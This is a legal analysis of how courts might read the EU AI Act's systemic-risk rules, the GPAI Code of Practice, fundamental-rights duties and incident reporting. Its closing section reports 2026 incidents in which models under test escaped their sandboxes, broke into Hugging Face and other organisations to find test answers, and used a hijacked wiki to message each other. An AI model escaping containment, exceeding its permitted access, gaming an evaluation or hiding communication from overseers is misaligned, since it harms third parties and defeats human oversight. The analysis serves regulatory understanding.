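The geographic reach of a risk may also be disputed. Amazon complained that a platform popular in a single country could escape the DSA's duties even if most people there used it. The judges replied that such a platform is less likely to cause risks at EU level. Article 55 of the AI Act also refers to systemic risks "at Union level", so a provider could argue that a model's influence on one small country's election is a national matter. The provider would then have to address the judges' remark, in the same judgment, that the EU has a democratic process of its own.

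### "Specific to the high-impact capabilities"

This is the element on which a narrow reading would exclude most. Hacker and colleagues distinguish three ways to read it.

- **By kind of risk.** A risk counts only if it is of a kind that less capable models do not pose at all.
- **By level of risk.** A risk counts if it is significantly greater in the most advanced models than in weaker ones.
- **By presence of the capability.** A risk counts if it comes from any ability that the most advanced models have, even one that weaker models share, such as writing text.

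Suppose an older model creates a 2 in 10,000 chance each year that somebody will use it to cause a deadly outbreak, and a frontier model creates a 10 in 10,000 chance. The outbreaks would be equally bad, so the frontier model's risk is five times as large. That risk is specific to high-impact capabilities if judges look at the level of risk, but not if they look at the kind, since both models pose a risk of an outbreak. Now suppose both models give a wrong drug dose in one answer out of 500. That risk is specific only if judges look at whether the model has high-impact capabilities.

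Hacker and colleagues would like the law to cover every risk from an ability that frontier models have, but they conclude that the comparison of levels is the correct reading of the current text. Article 3(2) defines risk as a combination of probability and severity, both matters of degree. According to recital 110, systemic risks increase with a model's capabilities. Article 51 links high-impact capabilities to benchmarks and training computation, so the legislature must have meant more by the term than an ordinary ability to produce text.

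The best reading of "specific" in the definition of systemic risk probably lies between two extremes, and the case law counts against both. If only new kinds of risk counted, almost none would qualify, since older models can already help with cyberattacks and disinformation. Article 55 would then have little effect, a result the Court of Justice avoids where it can. If risks from every ability shared with older models counted, the word "specific" would be redundant, and in *Österreichische Post* the Court declined to read a provision in a way that made some of its words redundant.

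If courts compare levels, a risk can stop being specific to high-impact capabilities once weaker models catch up, even though it remains just as large. A broad reading would reduce this problem by comparing a model with what was available before it and its rivals came out. A narrow reading would compare it with whatever people can download today, so a provider could cite other companies' careless releases as a reason to test less.

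### The Union market and the value chain

If the market requirement means that a risk must affect commerce, harms such as false information that damages public debate without causing measurable financial loss may not count as systemic risks. Hacker and colleagues criticise this reading and suggest instead that the EU's market is a legal construction that includes the protection of fundamental rights, so serious damage to those rights is damage to the market. They concede that the wording is not conclusive, because Article 3(65) still seems to require a separate impact on the market.

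A court may never have to choose between the two theories. Under the definition, the impact on the market may arise "due to" negative effects on health, safety, security, rights or society, and catastrophes disrupt trade anyway. But the market-impact requirement does matter for diffuse harms, and most disputes about those concern fundamental rights.

The word "significant" will cause more arguments than "market". Karathanasis points out in *Fitting “Systemic Risks” into a Taxonomy in the EU CoP* that "high-impact" and "significant impact" look redundant together and invite confusion about whether the law addresses the source of the risk or its effects. *Amazon* suggests judging significance by how many people a risk could reach. That test works for a flaw in a widely used model, but for rare catastrophes a court would have to consider how severe the harm would be, which the definition of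 risk in Article 3(2) allows.

Courts would probably read the value-chain requirement to mean that the model's dangerous ability must be able to reach many users and products. A provider might argue for a more literal reading. If a terrorist uses a chatbot directly to make a pathogen, the disease spreads from person to person and not through any company's product, so the risk arguably does not spread "across the value chain". A court is unlikely to accept that argument, because the legislature named biological weapons as an example in recital 110.

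### An open or a closed set of risks

The experts who drafted the Code of Practice turned the definition into a procedure, which Hacker and colleagues describe in detail. Appendix 1.4 of the Code names four "specified systemic risks":

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks;
- loss of control over a model;
- cyber offence;
- harmful manipulation.

Every provider that follows the Code has to assess these four risks and, under Measure 2.1, look for others. The provider starts from five broad types (risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole), lists what its own model might cause, examines the nature and sources of each risk, and decides which are systemic. To help with this, the Code's appendices list 14 capabilities, 10 tendencies and 13 features of a model's release and use that can be sources of risk. They also list warning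 signs, such as harm that develops faster than anyone can respond, or that no one can reverse.

A provider arguing for a closed set would say that the four specified risks are the only ones anybody has defined well enough to test for. The Commission has confirmed the Code as a way to comply. A provider faces large fines and cannot prepare for dangers that a regulator thinks of afterwards. Under *Nilsson*, the examples in recital 110 cannot create duties by themselves.

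The text of the Act weighs against this argument. Article 3(65) defines systemic risk by conditions rather than a list, so any risk that meets them is systemic. The list of examples in recital 110 is also open-ended. Measure 2.1 of the Code leaves the set open too, so a provider that relied on the Code to close it would be ignoring that measure. Even the DSA, which does list categories of risk, defines them so broadly that the General Court applied all four to an online shop.

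A court will therefore almost certainly treat the set as open. The harder question is how thoroughly a provider has to search for risks beyond the four specified. Suppose fifty banks build trading software on the same model, and all fifty programs react to a false rumour by selling the same bonds at the same time. The risk affects the market and spreads through products, and it may well be specific to models good enough to trade unsupervised. A provider that considered this danger and rejected it for stated reasons would be in a fairly strong position, while one that never considered it could argue only that the Code did not mention it.

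Some failures also come from several models acting together. Hacker and colleagues think both laws overlook these risks. A narrow reader would agree that such risks fall outside the AI Act, because Article 55 requires a provider to assess its own model. A broad reader could point to the plural "models" in Article 3(65) and to the Code's appendices, which list collusion with other models as a possible source of systemic risk. On a sensible middle reading, a provider must test how its model behaves towards other models but need not predict what the whole market will do.

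### Getting out of the class

The legislature based its presumption on training computation because developers know it early. The European Commission expects a provider to estimate the total before the main training run begins, and to notify the Commission if the estimate exceeds 10²⁵ operations. The notification must give the figure to two significant digits and explain the method. If the estimate is lower, the provider must keep counting the computation it uses, because the Commission treats all later training by the same company as part of the same model.

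A provider whose model exceeds the threshold can try to have it removed from the systemic-risk class in two ways. It can argue that the model lacks high-impact capabilities, using benchmark results or forecasts of them. Or it can accept that the model has these capabilities but argue that it still poses no systemic risk. Hacker and colleagues support the legal basis for the second argument. In their view, high-impact capabilities are necessary but not sufficient for systemic risk, so a model must also meet the definition in Article 3(65).

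Their example of a model that might not meet it is one with near-perfect guardrails, but the Commission disagrees. Its guidelines say a provider cannot avoid classification by pointing to safeguards, because the model still poses risks that need continued assessment. The Commission has the better argument, since a provider released from the class because of its safeguards would no longer have a duty under Article 55 to maintain them. The General Court also told Amazon that checks that have worked so far do not rule out later harm, which supports the Commission. The provider's best reply is that Article 52(2) refers to a model's "specific characteristics", and a model that never learned any virology is different from one that has learned to refuse questions about it.

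The Commission may also have gone too far in how it plans to assess providers' arguments against the presumption. Article 52(2) requires "sufficiently substantiated arguments", but the Commission says in its guidelines that it will check whether those arguments are "manifestly calling into question" the presumption. The word "manifestly" comes from the Digital Markets Act and does not appear in Article 52 of the AI Act. A provider could fairly object that the legislature had used the stricter formula two years earlier and chose to leave it out of the AI Act. A judge who follows the gatekeeper cases may still apply a strict standard.

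Making the argument does not suspend any duties, so Article 55 applies while the Commission considers it. Before rejecting the argument, the Commission sends the provider a draft decision and hears its views. If the Commission accepts the argument, the duties end on the day the provider learns of the decision. They can return if the facts change substantially or turn out to have been wrong.

### Better models from the same computation

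Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. Suppose the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds every year. After two years, a developer could match the models that first worried the legislature using about 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations, a ninth of the 10²⁵ threshold. The most capable models would also have improved by then, and many models above the threshold would be far less capable than they are.

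The presumption would then cover some models it should leave out and miss some it should cover. Hacker and colleagues add that training computation does not show how a model is used, so the threshold can miss a small model on which critical infrastructure depends and include a large one that hardly anybody uses. The legislature expected some of this and, in *Recital 111*, as published by the European Commission, called for benchmarks to supplement the threshold.

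Judges cannot update the threshold themselves. In *Amazon*, the General Court accepted a fixed user threshold partly because nobody disputed that a case-by-case test would take longer and cost the Commission more. The same reasoning supports a fixed compute threshold, even an outdated one. But the AI Act's threshold, unlike the DSA's, creates only a rebuttable presumption. If most models above 10²⁵ FLOP were ordinary, a court could not sensibly insist that only exceptional ones may leave the class. An outdated threshold would therefore make successful rebuttals more common, even though the word "exceptionally" seems to require that they be rare.

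Suppose a company wastes much of its budget and uses 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train a weak model. The Commission will count the excess over the threshold against the company. But if the model's test results are clearly below those of the leading models, even a broad reading gives little reason to keep it in the systemic-risk class, because the extra duties are meant to address risks specific to high-impact capabilities.

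Much depends on which models count as "the most advanced". In a September 2025 draft of their paper, Hacker, Kasirzadeh and Edwards argued for a largely fixed standard, such as the best models of August 2024. They objected that a moving standard would release a model from the duties while it was still as widely used and as dangerous as before, and when its developer might be neglecting it. In its guidelines, the Commission rejected a fixed standard.

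The words "most advanced" support the Commission's reading, since a model from 2024 would no longer fit that description a few years later. A fixed standard would also cover more and more unremarkable models as the technology improved. The Commission compares a model with the frontier "at the time of notification", so a court could hold that a model which qualified then stays in the class until the Commission decides otherwise. That would meet part of the objection, because providers could not drop their duties as soon as a rival released something better.

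### A capable model below the threshold

Suppose a company trains a model with 8 × 10²⁴ operations. The model is mediocre at law, medicine and languages, but it finds and exploits software flaws as well as the best models on the market.

The model was trained with four-fifths of the threshold amount of compute, so it is not presumed to have high-impact capabilities. Further training with more than 2 × 10²⁴ operations would trigger the presumption. Even without the presumption, Article 51(1)(a) classifies the model as one with systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities.

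On a broad reading, this model has high-impact capabilities because it matches the most advanced models at something dangerous. Its poor Finnish doesn't reduce the harm if it helps someone break into a hospital's network. On a narrow reading, the model as a whole must be among the most advanced. The Commission's guidelines support the narrow reading, perhaps by accident, because the Commission wrote that having high-impact capabilities is equivalent to being among the most advanced models.

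If the broad reading is right, the company has had the duties of Article 55 since the day its model caught up, though it may not have known. The Commission says that only computation currently triggers a notification, and it has not yet specified benchmarks for measuring capabilities. The company would have to compare its results with those of competitors who test differently. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that providers' own criteria still partly determine what "frontier" means. A judge will hesitate to find that a company broke a duty whose trigger depended on its rivals' unpublished measurements.

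The Commission can avoid the problem by designating the model under Article 51(1)(b). Under the criteria in Annex XIII, the amount of computation used to train the model counts against designation. Its results on cyber benchmarks, its autonomy and the tools it can use count in favour, and a large number of business users would too.

The scientific panel can start the process with a reasoned alert if it suspects that a model meets the conditions of Article 51 or poses a concrete risk at Union level. The Commission appointed the panel only on 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*.

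The company's duties would begin when it learned of the designation, so it would not have to answer for the preceding months. That makes designation easier to defend in court than automatic classification. The Commission's power to designate also weakens the case for a broad reading of Article 51(1)(a), because judges fill gaps that the legislature overlooked, and here the legislature anticipated a capable model with a small training budget and let the Commission designate it. The best argument for a broad reading is that the Commission has put off work on its designation criteria, and until it acts, such a model can be on sale without anybody having a duty to test it for systemic risks.

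A court will probably uphold a well-documented designation of this model. It will be more reluctant to accept that the company was in breach before the Commission said anything. Judges may be less sympathetic if the company knew from its own tests that its model matched the most advanced models and did not tell the Commission.

The answer could change if another company added the cyber skills. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that, under the guidelines, a company that modifies another's model normally becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. For this model, that is about 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations. A specialist firm could add the skills with far less computation and remain a customer. But the one-third test is only indicative, so the Commission could still treat the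 firm as a provider if the modification significantly changed the model's capabilities or systemic risk.

### What a provider has to assess

For a company already in the class, these disputes determine what goes into its risk assessment.

| Possible harm | On a narrow reading | On a broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Expert help in making a pathogen | Assess | Assess |
| Cyberattacks | Assess the skills that weaker models lack | Also assess simple fraud and phishing, which weaker models can do |
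| Many banks' trading programs selling at once | Leave out, as a failure of several products | Assess, because one model underlies them all |
| Wrong drug doses in hospital software | Leave out if weaker models err as often | Assess if many hospitals depend on the model |
| Manipulation of an election in one small country | Doubtful, as a national risk | Assess, because the same method would work elsewhere |

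Both readings cover the worst dangers. A provider that wants to exclude any other risk will need measurements of weaker models as well as its own, because only a comparison can show that the risk is not specific to high-impact capabilities. If a test is easy to run, assessing the risk may be simpler than proving that the law does not require the assessment.

A provider must also assign people to manage each risk it adds. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets the part of the Code on internal responsibilities by its wording, context and purpose, much as a court would. Under Measure 8.1, a provider must assign responsibility for overseeing systemic risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. It must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power.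 On a broad reading, the provider would need someone to own the risk of a bond sell-off, with a budget for testing how fifty copies of its model react to the same rumour.

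## Whether risks to fundamental rights fall within the duties

Two of the definitions behind Article 55 mention fundamental rights in different ways. The definition of systemic risk refers to negative effects on those rights, while the definition of a serious incident refers to infringements of obligations "under Union law" that protect them. A risk can therefore count as systemic even if no one breaks a law. A serious incident of this kind requires a breach, though the wording requires hardly any effect on the rights themselves.

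If people stop discussing politics with a chatbot because they suspect it keeps records, free expression suffers, though perhaps nobody has broken the law. By contrast, when a clinic's AI assistant emails one patient's file to another patient, somebody has infringed the GDPR, but nobody would call the mistake a risk to the Union market.

The Charter mainly binds the EU's institutions, and governments when they apply EU law. Companies' obligations come mostly from legislation such as the GDPR and the equal treatment directives. A provider could therefore argue, on technical grounds, that an employer who rejects somebody for her ethnic origin breaks a national statute and not an obligation "under Union law", since under *Faccini Dori* a directive cannot impose duties on a private employer. This argument should fail because Article 77 of the AI Act refers to national bodies that enforce "obligations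 under Union law protecting fundamental rights, including the right to non-discrimination", and those bodies mostly enforce national law implementing directives.

### The drafts of the Code of Practice

The experts who drafted the Code changed the place of fundamental rights several times in eight months.

| Version | Place of fundamental rights |
|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Large-scale discrimination is one of six listed systemic risks |
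| Second draft, December 2024 | Fundamental rights are among the "additional risks for consideration" |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Risks to fundamental rights are optional |
| Final Code, July 2025 | Fundamental rights are one of the five types of risk a provider must search, but not one of the four specified risks |

The third draft caused the most protest. It required every provider to assess a "selected" list of risks, but put risks to fundamental rights on an optional list. A provider would consider an optional risk if it was reasonably foreseeable, but would add it to its assessment only if it was specific to high-impact capabilities.

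The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) explained that providers had to define an unacceptable level for each risk they selected, and that outside assessors had to check only the risks the provider had identified. A provider that never selected discrimination would therefore have had no level of discrimination that could stop a release, and no outside assessor would have been responsible for noticing the omission.

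Many other groups objected, as did the members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act. CDT's open letter to Commission Executive Vice-President Virkkunen, *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), also criticised the drafters for making measures against child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images voluntary. The human rights group WITNESS (2025) and the Center for AI and Digital Policy raised similar concerns. According to Tech Policy Press, the Code had two tiers of risk from the start, but the drafters had now relabelled the second tier from "additional" to "optional". Laura Lázaro Cabrera of CDT Europe told Euronews (2025) that the draft confirmed what many had feared. In November 2026 she became co-chair of the AI Act Advisory Forum, which advises the Commission (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

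The drafters defended the change by saying other laws could deal with these risks better. Hacker and colleagues describe a struggle in the working groups, where both the big American providers and people worried about existential risk wanted to focus on AI safety. Hacker and colleagues concede that the word "specific" gave that side a valid legal argument, since much simpler algorithms have discriminated since the 2010s.

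### The final Code and the Commission's statement

The final Code is a compromise. A provider that signs it must consider fundamental rights when it looks for risks beyond the four specified ones. The appendices name possible sources of such risks, including discriminatory bias and capabilities that could cause "persistent and serious" infringements. But among the four specified risks, only the description of harmful manipulation mentions fundamental rights. A signatory must still analyse whether its model's bias is a systemic risk, though it may conclude that it is not.

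WITNESS called the final Code a significant step towards embedding fundamental rights, but criticised the closed-door talks with industry that preceded it. Hacker and colleagues still see a gap, because providers may not take this indirect route seriously.

The objection that a voluntary code cannot narrow a statutory duty is weaker against the final Code than against the third draft, because the final Code repeats the conditions in Article 3(65) and leaves the set of risks open.

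In its enforcement statement of August 2026, the European Commission listed threats to fundamental rights alongside the four specified risks. A press statement does not change the law, and judges will give it little weight, but it shows providers what the regulator thinks. But the Commission introduced all five examples as risks of "large-scale harm", so it was not claiming that every threat to someone's rights is systemic. Hacker and colleagues predicted in 2025 that the Commission would at first leave discrimination to the companies that make or use high-risk systems, and the statement does not rule that out.

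### Whether bias comes from high-impact capabilities

Supporters of a broad reading start from the Charter. In the introduction to *Artificial Intelligence and Fundamental Rights*, Raue, von Ungern-Sternberg and colleagues (2025) argue that the rule that EU laws must be read consistently with the Charter applies all the more to the AI Act because it mentions fundamental rights so often. They also warn that some GDPR duties are too broad, or that people have interpreted them too broadly, and call for care to avoid undue burdens under the AI Act.

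Judges can use the Charter to choose between possible meanings, but not to ignore the word "specific" in the AI Act's definition of systemic risk. The best reading is probably one that compares the level of risk in advanced and weaker models. On that reading, much of the dispute is factual and concerns whether more advanced models discriminate more.

The evidence Hacker and colleagues collected is mixed. Training on human feedback can reduce open bias, sometimes more so in larger models, but subtle bias seemed to grow with size in the Llama and OpenAI model families. CDT cites a study of African-American English in which larger models understood the dialect better but were more prejudiced against its speakers. Most of this research tested models from 2024 or earlier, so a judge in 2029 would need new measurements.

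Hacker and colleagues nevertheless conclude that large-scale discrimination is a systemic risk, partly because companies use the most advanced models so widely. That reason is doubtful. Article 3(65) ties reach to impact on the market, which is a separate condition, and a weak but popular model would reach just as many people. Hacker and colleagues exclude false statements by chatbots ("hallucinations") because better models make fewer of them. In one study they cite, the rate fell from 40 percent for GPT-3.5 to 29 percent for GPT-4. If new tests showed that discrimination also falls as models improve, the same reasoning would exclude it.

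The arguments for including risks to fundamental rights are more convincing on the market condition. Biased hiring keeps qualified people out of jobs, biased lending keeps money from sound businesses, and people who expect unfair treatment may avoid online services altogether. A court could find that these effects have a significant impact on the Union market under the ordinary meaning of the words.

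Privacy is harder to fit into the definition. All current models may leak personal information from their training data or invent damaging claims about real people. Hacker and colleagues doubt that anyone would classify a model as a systemic risk for that alone, since almost every general-purpose model would then qualify. A provider whose model is already classified as a systemic risk can use the same argument to leave ordinary leaks out of its assessment. The argument would be weaker for a new ability, such as working out a stranger's identity and address from a few holiday photographs, if older models could not do this.

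### Whether other laws are enough

CDT answered the drafters' defence law by law:

- **The AI Act's rules on high-risk systems** apply only if the finished product is high-risk. The maker's risk management covers only risks that it can reasonably reduce through the product's design or by providing technical information. A bias in the underlying model may not be one of them.
- **The GDPR** may not apply to a model at all, because data protection authorities decide case by case whether a model is anonymous.
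- **The Digital Services Act** requires an assessment of risks to fundamental rights, but only from very large platforms and search engines.
- **The Digital Markets Act** contains no duty to assess such risks.

This list omits the equality directives, which address discrimination most directly. They already forbid employers to discriminate, whatever software they use, but applicants rarely know why they were rejected. In *Meister* (C-415/10, 2012), a software developer of Russian origin was turned down twice for a job in Germany and asked whether the company had hired somebody else. The Court held that EU law did not entitle her to that information, although a national court could treat the company's refusal to disclose it as one sign of discrimination.

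The European Commission's overview page *AI Act* states that existing legislation is "insufficient" for the challenges AI brings, and gives an unfair hiring decision as an example. Supporters of both the broad and narrow interpretations can cite this passage. The same page lists CV-sorting software as high-risk, which suggests that the Commission regards the rules on high-risk systems as the remedy for unfair hiring decisions.

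The legislature has also banned some harms to rights. Since December 2026, a prohibition in the AI Act has covered non-consensual intimate images, one of the abuses in the open letter. A provider can argue that the legislature handles such harms where they occur rather than through Article 55.

The Act's treatment of overlapping laws favours a broad reading. Under Article 73, if another EU law already requires equivalent incident reports from the maker of certain high-risk systems, the maker no longer has to report most kinds of incident under the AI Act, but it must still report infringements of fundamental rights. *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* (2025), by the law firm A&O Shearman, gives the example of an AI system that manages a power supply and discriminates against low-income areas. The maker must report the discrimination under the AI Act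 even though another law covers disruptions to the supply. The legislature evidently did not think the other reporting laws were enough for infringements of rights.

### The missing word "serious"

The European Commission has tried to limit which infringements of fundamental rights count as incidents. Its *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) is about high-risk systems, but it interprets a definition that also applies to model providers. The Commission acknowledged that the clause on fundamental rights lacks the word "serious". It still wanted a narrow reading, under which only infringements that "significantly interfere with Charter-protected rights on a large scale" would be reportable. It reasoned that authorities would otherwise receive many reports that required no action.

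As of early December 2026, the European Commission does not appear to have published a final version of its draft guidance on incident reporting. In its questionnaire, *Targeted stakeholder consultation on the Commissions guidance on incident reporting*, the Commission asked for examples of infringements that would and would not meet its test, so it had not yet decided exactly which infringements would meet it. The consultation ran until 7 November 2025, and the law firm Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026. When the Commission proposed its amendments to the AI Act later in November 2025, it listed the guidance as still under preparation. The postponement of the high-risk rules has made a final version less urgent.

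A court would not have to follow even a final version, and the Act's text gives it reasons to hesitate. The recital on incident reporting, reproduced by Springlex (2024), also omits "serious" before infringements of fundamental rights, so the omission is unlikely to be a mistake. The drafting history also suggests that it was deliberate. The Commission's 2021 proposal treated breaches of fundamental-rights obligations separately from serious incidents and required companies to report both. The legislature later merged the two under one name without adding a seriousness threshold for rights breaches.

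The Commission can reply that the defined term is "serious incident". It also wants to align reporting with the work of the OECD, whose definition of a serious AI incident requires a "serious" violation of human rights or a "serious breach" of the relevant obligations. But this comparison gives the Commission limited support, because the OECD also defines an ordinary AI incident. That definition doesn't use "serious" to qualify breaches of rights, so its wording is closer to Article 3(49)(c).

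*Österreichische Post* is the main precedent against the Commission, because the Court refused to add a threshold of seriousness that the GDPR did not contain. But the AI Act does include the word "serious" in the term it defines, "serious incident". A court could reasonably rely on that word to exclude trivial breaches, such as a chatbot replying a day late to one customer's data request.

The phrase "on a large scale" is much harder to justify, because an infringement can be serious without affecting many people. One death is enough for a serious incident under the first clause of the definition. If a faulty face-recognition match puts an innocent man in jail for a month, the infringement is serious although it affects one person. The legislature also defined a separate category of "widespread infringement", based partly on how many member states it affects, and gave it a shorter reporting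 deadline, so it could have written a test of scale here too if it had wanted one.

A court will probably accept that an infringement must be significant but reject a general requirement that it be large in scale. The Commission's examples hardly depend on scale. One is a recruitment system that excludes candidates because of their ethnicity or gender, with no minimum number of candidates affected.

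### One model behind four thousand employers

Suppose 30 companies sell recruitment software built on one systemic-risk model, and 4,000 employers use it to screen 2 million applications a year. A tenth of the applications come from people with Arabic names. Their CVs are as good as everybody else's, but the software shortlists 24 percent of their applications and 30 percent of the rest. At the higher rate, another 12,000 of their applications would be shortlisted each year.

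The average employer receives 500 applications, 50 of them from this group. It shortlists 12 people from the group instead of 15, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A software company sees about 6,700 applications from the group and could find the pattern if it checked for it. The model's provider could find it before release by giving the model pairs of CVs that differ only in the name.

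| | Must the provider assess the risk beforehand? | Must it report afterwards? |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow reading | Only if weaker models discriminate clearly less | Only after a significant, large-scale infringement |
| Broad reading | Yes, because the effect is foreseeable and reaches thousands of employers | Yes, even after one unlawful rejection |

On the narrow reading, the assessment depends on how the advanced model's six-point gap compares with the gap weaker models produce. If theirs is two points, the advanced model's gap is three times as large, and the risk is specific to its capabilities in the sense of being much greater. If theirs is seven points, the risk is not specific to those capabilities, although the same 12,000 people lose out. The provider could then leave the risk out of its full assessment, but under the Code it would still have to record why.

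The provider could add that the software companies are better placed to deal with hiring, because they can test the finished product and will have the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems from 2 December 2027. This is a good argument about detecting problems, but a weaker one about fixing them. Even if a software company hides applicants' names, the model may infer from a language or a school what the names would have revealed, and only the provider can retrain the model. A judge who remembers *SCHUFA* may see this as a gap in protection, while one who thinks the legislature divided the work deliberately will answer that the provider must tell the software companies about the model's limitations and leave the rest to them.

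The provider will most likely have to run the paired-CV test, because recruitment is an obvious use and the test costs little to run. Whether the provider must also treat the bias as a systemic risk, with a full evaluation and mitigation, will depend on how weaker models perform.

The duty to report is easier to decide. If the employers cannot justify the gap, they have infringed equality law, and the software has led them to do it. The Commission's draft also treats biased recruitment as a typical incident. A provider could object that nothing happened on any particular day, since the model has ranked people this way from the start, but a court is unlikely to think a fault matters less because it is permanent.

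The one difficulty with the narrow test is deciding what to count. If "large scale" means the effect at a single employer, three lost places a year are not enough, and nobody has to report. The sensible figure for a model's provider is 12,000, because the AI Office supervises the model, not the employers. The provider would therefore have to report this case under either reading once it had good evidence of the pattern. If it knew of only one rejected applicant, it would have to report under the literal reading but not under the Commission's test. A court that required a significant infringement but not a large-scale one would have to decide how much one lost place on a shortlist matters.

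## Whether the duties reach testing and internal use before release

The duty to assess systemic risks is easiest to apply to a model that customers already use. It is much less clear whether it also covers a model that only the developer's own staff can access. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *Applicability of EU's AI rulebook raises string of thorny questions* that companies and lawyers were already asking in April 2025 how the Act applies during development. The question became practical in July 2026, when two developers disclosed that models under test had broken into other organisations' computers.

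### The incidents of 2026

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had attacked its systems. Five days later OpenAI disclosed that its models were responsible. Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that OpenAI had been measuring its models' hacking skills in a supposedly isolated environment, with some safeguards switched off. The models got out and broke into Hugging Face to find the answers to the test.

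The two models involved in the Hugging Face breach were GPT-5.6 Sol, which was OpenAI's latest public model by the time of the disclosure, and a more capable model that OpenAI had not released, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI says its own AI models broke out of testing* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reported that, in an August technical report, OpenAI attributed most of the intrusion to an internal research model that OpenAI never put on the market. The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that they had also reached other outside environments and that OpenAI had failed to act on several warning signs.

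OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, reported that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations during tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but the connection was open by mistake.

Press reports, such as PBS News' *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026), give the number of organisations hacked as three. That count was already incomplete in July, because Anthropic's first search had missed an incident from January 2026 in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 also broke into third parties' systems. In September, Anthropic published an assessment of that incident and the other three, which involved Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model. The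 four incidents do not include a case that the UK AI Security Institute reported in August, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the testers had deliberately given the model internet access in that case.

OpenAI confirmed in September that its agents had taken over a disused German-language wiki in the spring and used it to pass messages to each other. It filed an incident report with the Commission, but neither has publicly explained which obligation the report was meant to meet, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The filing does not show that the Act applied, because a company may report as a precaution.

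### The Commission's response

On 31 July, senior Commission officials said developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems* (2026). On 9 October, the Commission called a special meeting of its scientific panel about incidents in which developers had lost control of models, according to its *AI scientific panel* page.

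Five days later, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the break-ins. Commission Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen said the same day that the AI Office's requests for information covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use models. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) adds that the security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot escape.

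The most recent report, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), dates from 6 December. It relays a Bloomberg story that the Commission is preparing formal investigations of both companies and may open them in December or January. Bloomberg's unnamed sources said that the Commission wanted to know whether the break-ins had affected EU-based organisations, and that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

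The Commission would have to choose a legal theory to open proceedings, and the text of the Act makes that choice difficult. Opening proceedings would still not decide whether the Act applied.

### The exclusions and definitions

| Provision | Effect |
|---|---|
| Article 2(1)(a) | The Act applies to providers that place a general-purpose model on the EU market, or that place an AI system on the market or put it into service |
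| Article 3(9) and (10) | Placing on the market means first supplying a model or system for distribution or use on the EU market "in the course of a commercial activity", even for free |
| Article 3(11) | Putting into service means supplying an AI *system* for first use to a customer, or "for own use in the Union", for its intended purpose |
| Article 2(6) | The Act does not apply to systems or models that somebody developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development |
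| Article 2(8) | The Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a system or model goes on the market or into service, except for testing in real-world conditions |

Recital 97 in the preamble complicates this scheme. It states that the duties for general-purpose models should apply once a model is on the market, and that a model should count as being on the market if its provider builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service. It exempts a model used for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. It also states that systemic-risk models "should always be subject to the relevant obligations".

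Recital 114 calls for providers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them, "in particular prior to" their first release, and to take measures throughout the model's lifecycle. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* quotes the Commission's view that this lifecycle begins "at the start of the large pre-training run", the long first phase of training. This phase usually starts months before anyone outside the company can use the model.

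### Scannell and the Commission official

Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He thinks it would be a stretch to say that a company puts an agent into service when the agent escapes from a test. Küsters also thinks, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, that the Hugging Face break-in probably falls outside the Act's reporting duty. He regrets this because the most demanding tests take place before release, and he wants the Commission to clarify how companies should report incidents during such tests.

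Bot Mutiny quotes a Commission official who took a different position, speaking anonymously to Euronews: "We won't enforce in the testing phase," but if a model escapes and affects the EU market, "then the AI Act becomes enforceable". On this view, the condition was met because Hugging Face had customers in the EU. The Commission compares the situation to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

If the Commission will not enforce the duties during testing, as the official conceded, then it agrees with Scannell about every test in which the model stays contained, and they disagree only about what changes if the model escapes.

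The first weakness in the official's position is that Article 2(1)(a) applies to a provider that has placed a model on the market, and a model can affect the market without being placed on it. The definition of systemic risk does mention "impact" on the market, but that definition determines which risks a provider must deal with once the Act applies to it.

The other weakness is timing. If the Act began to apply only when the model escaped, OpenAI had no earlier duty under the Act to prevent the escape. The Commission could then demand that OpenAI limit the damage, but it could not object to how the company had secured the test. To object to the test's security, the Commission would have to go much further than the official did and argue that the duty already applied during testing, but that it chooses not to enforce the duty when nothing goes wrong.

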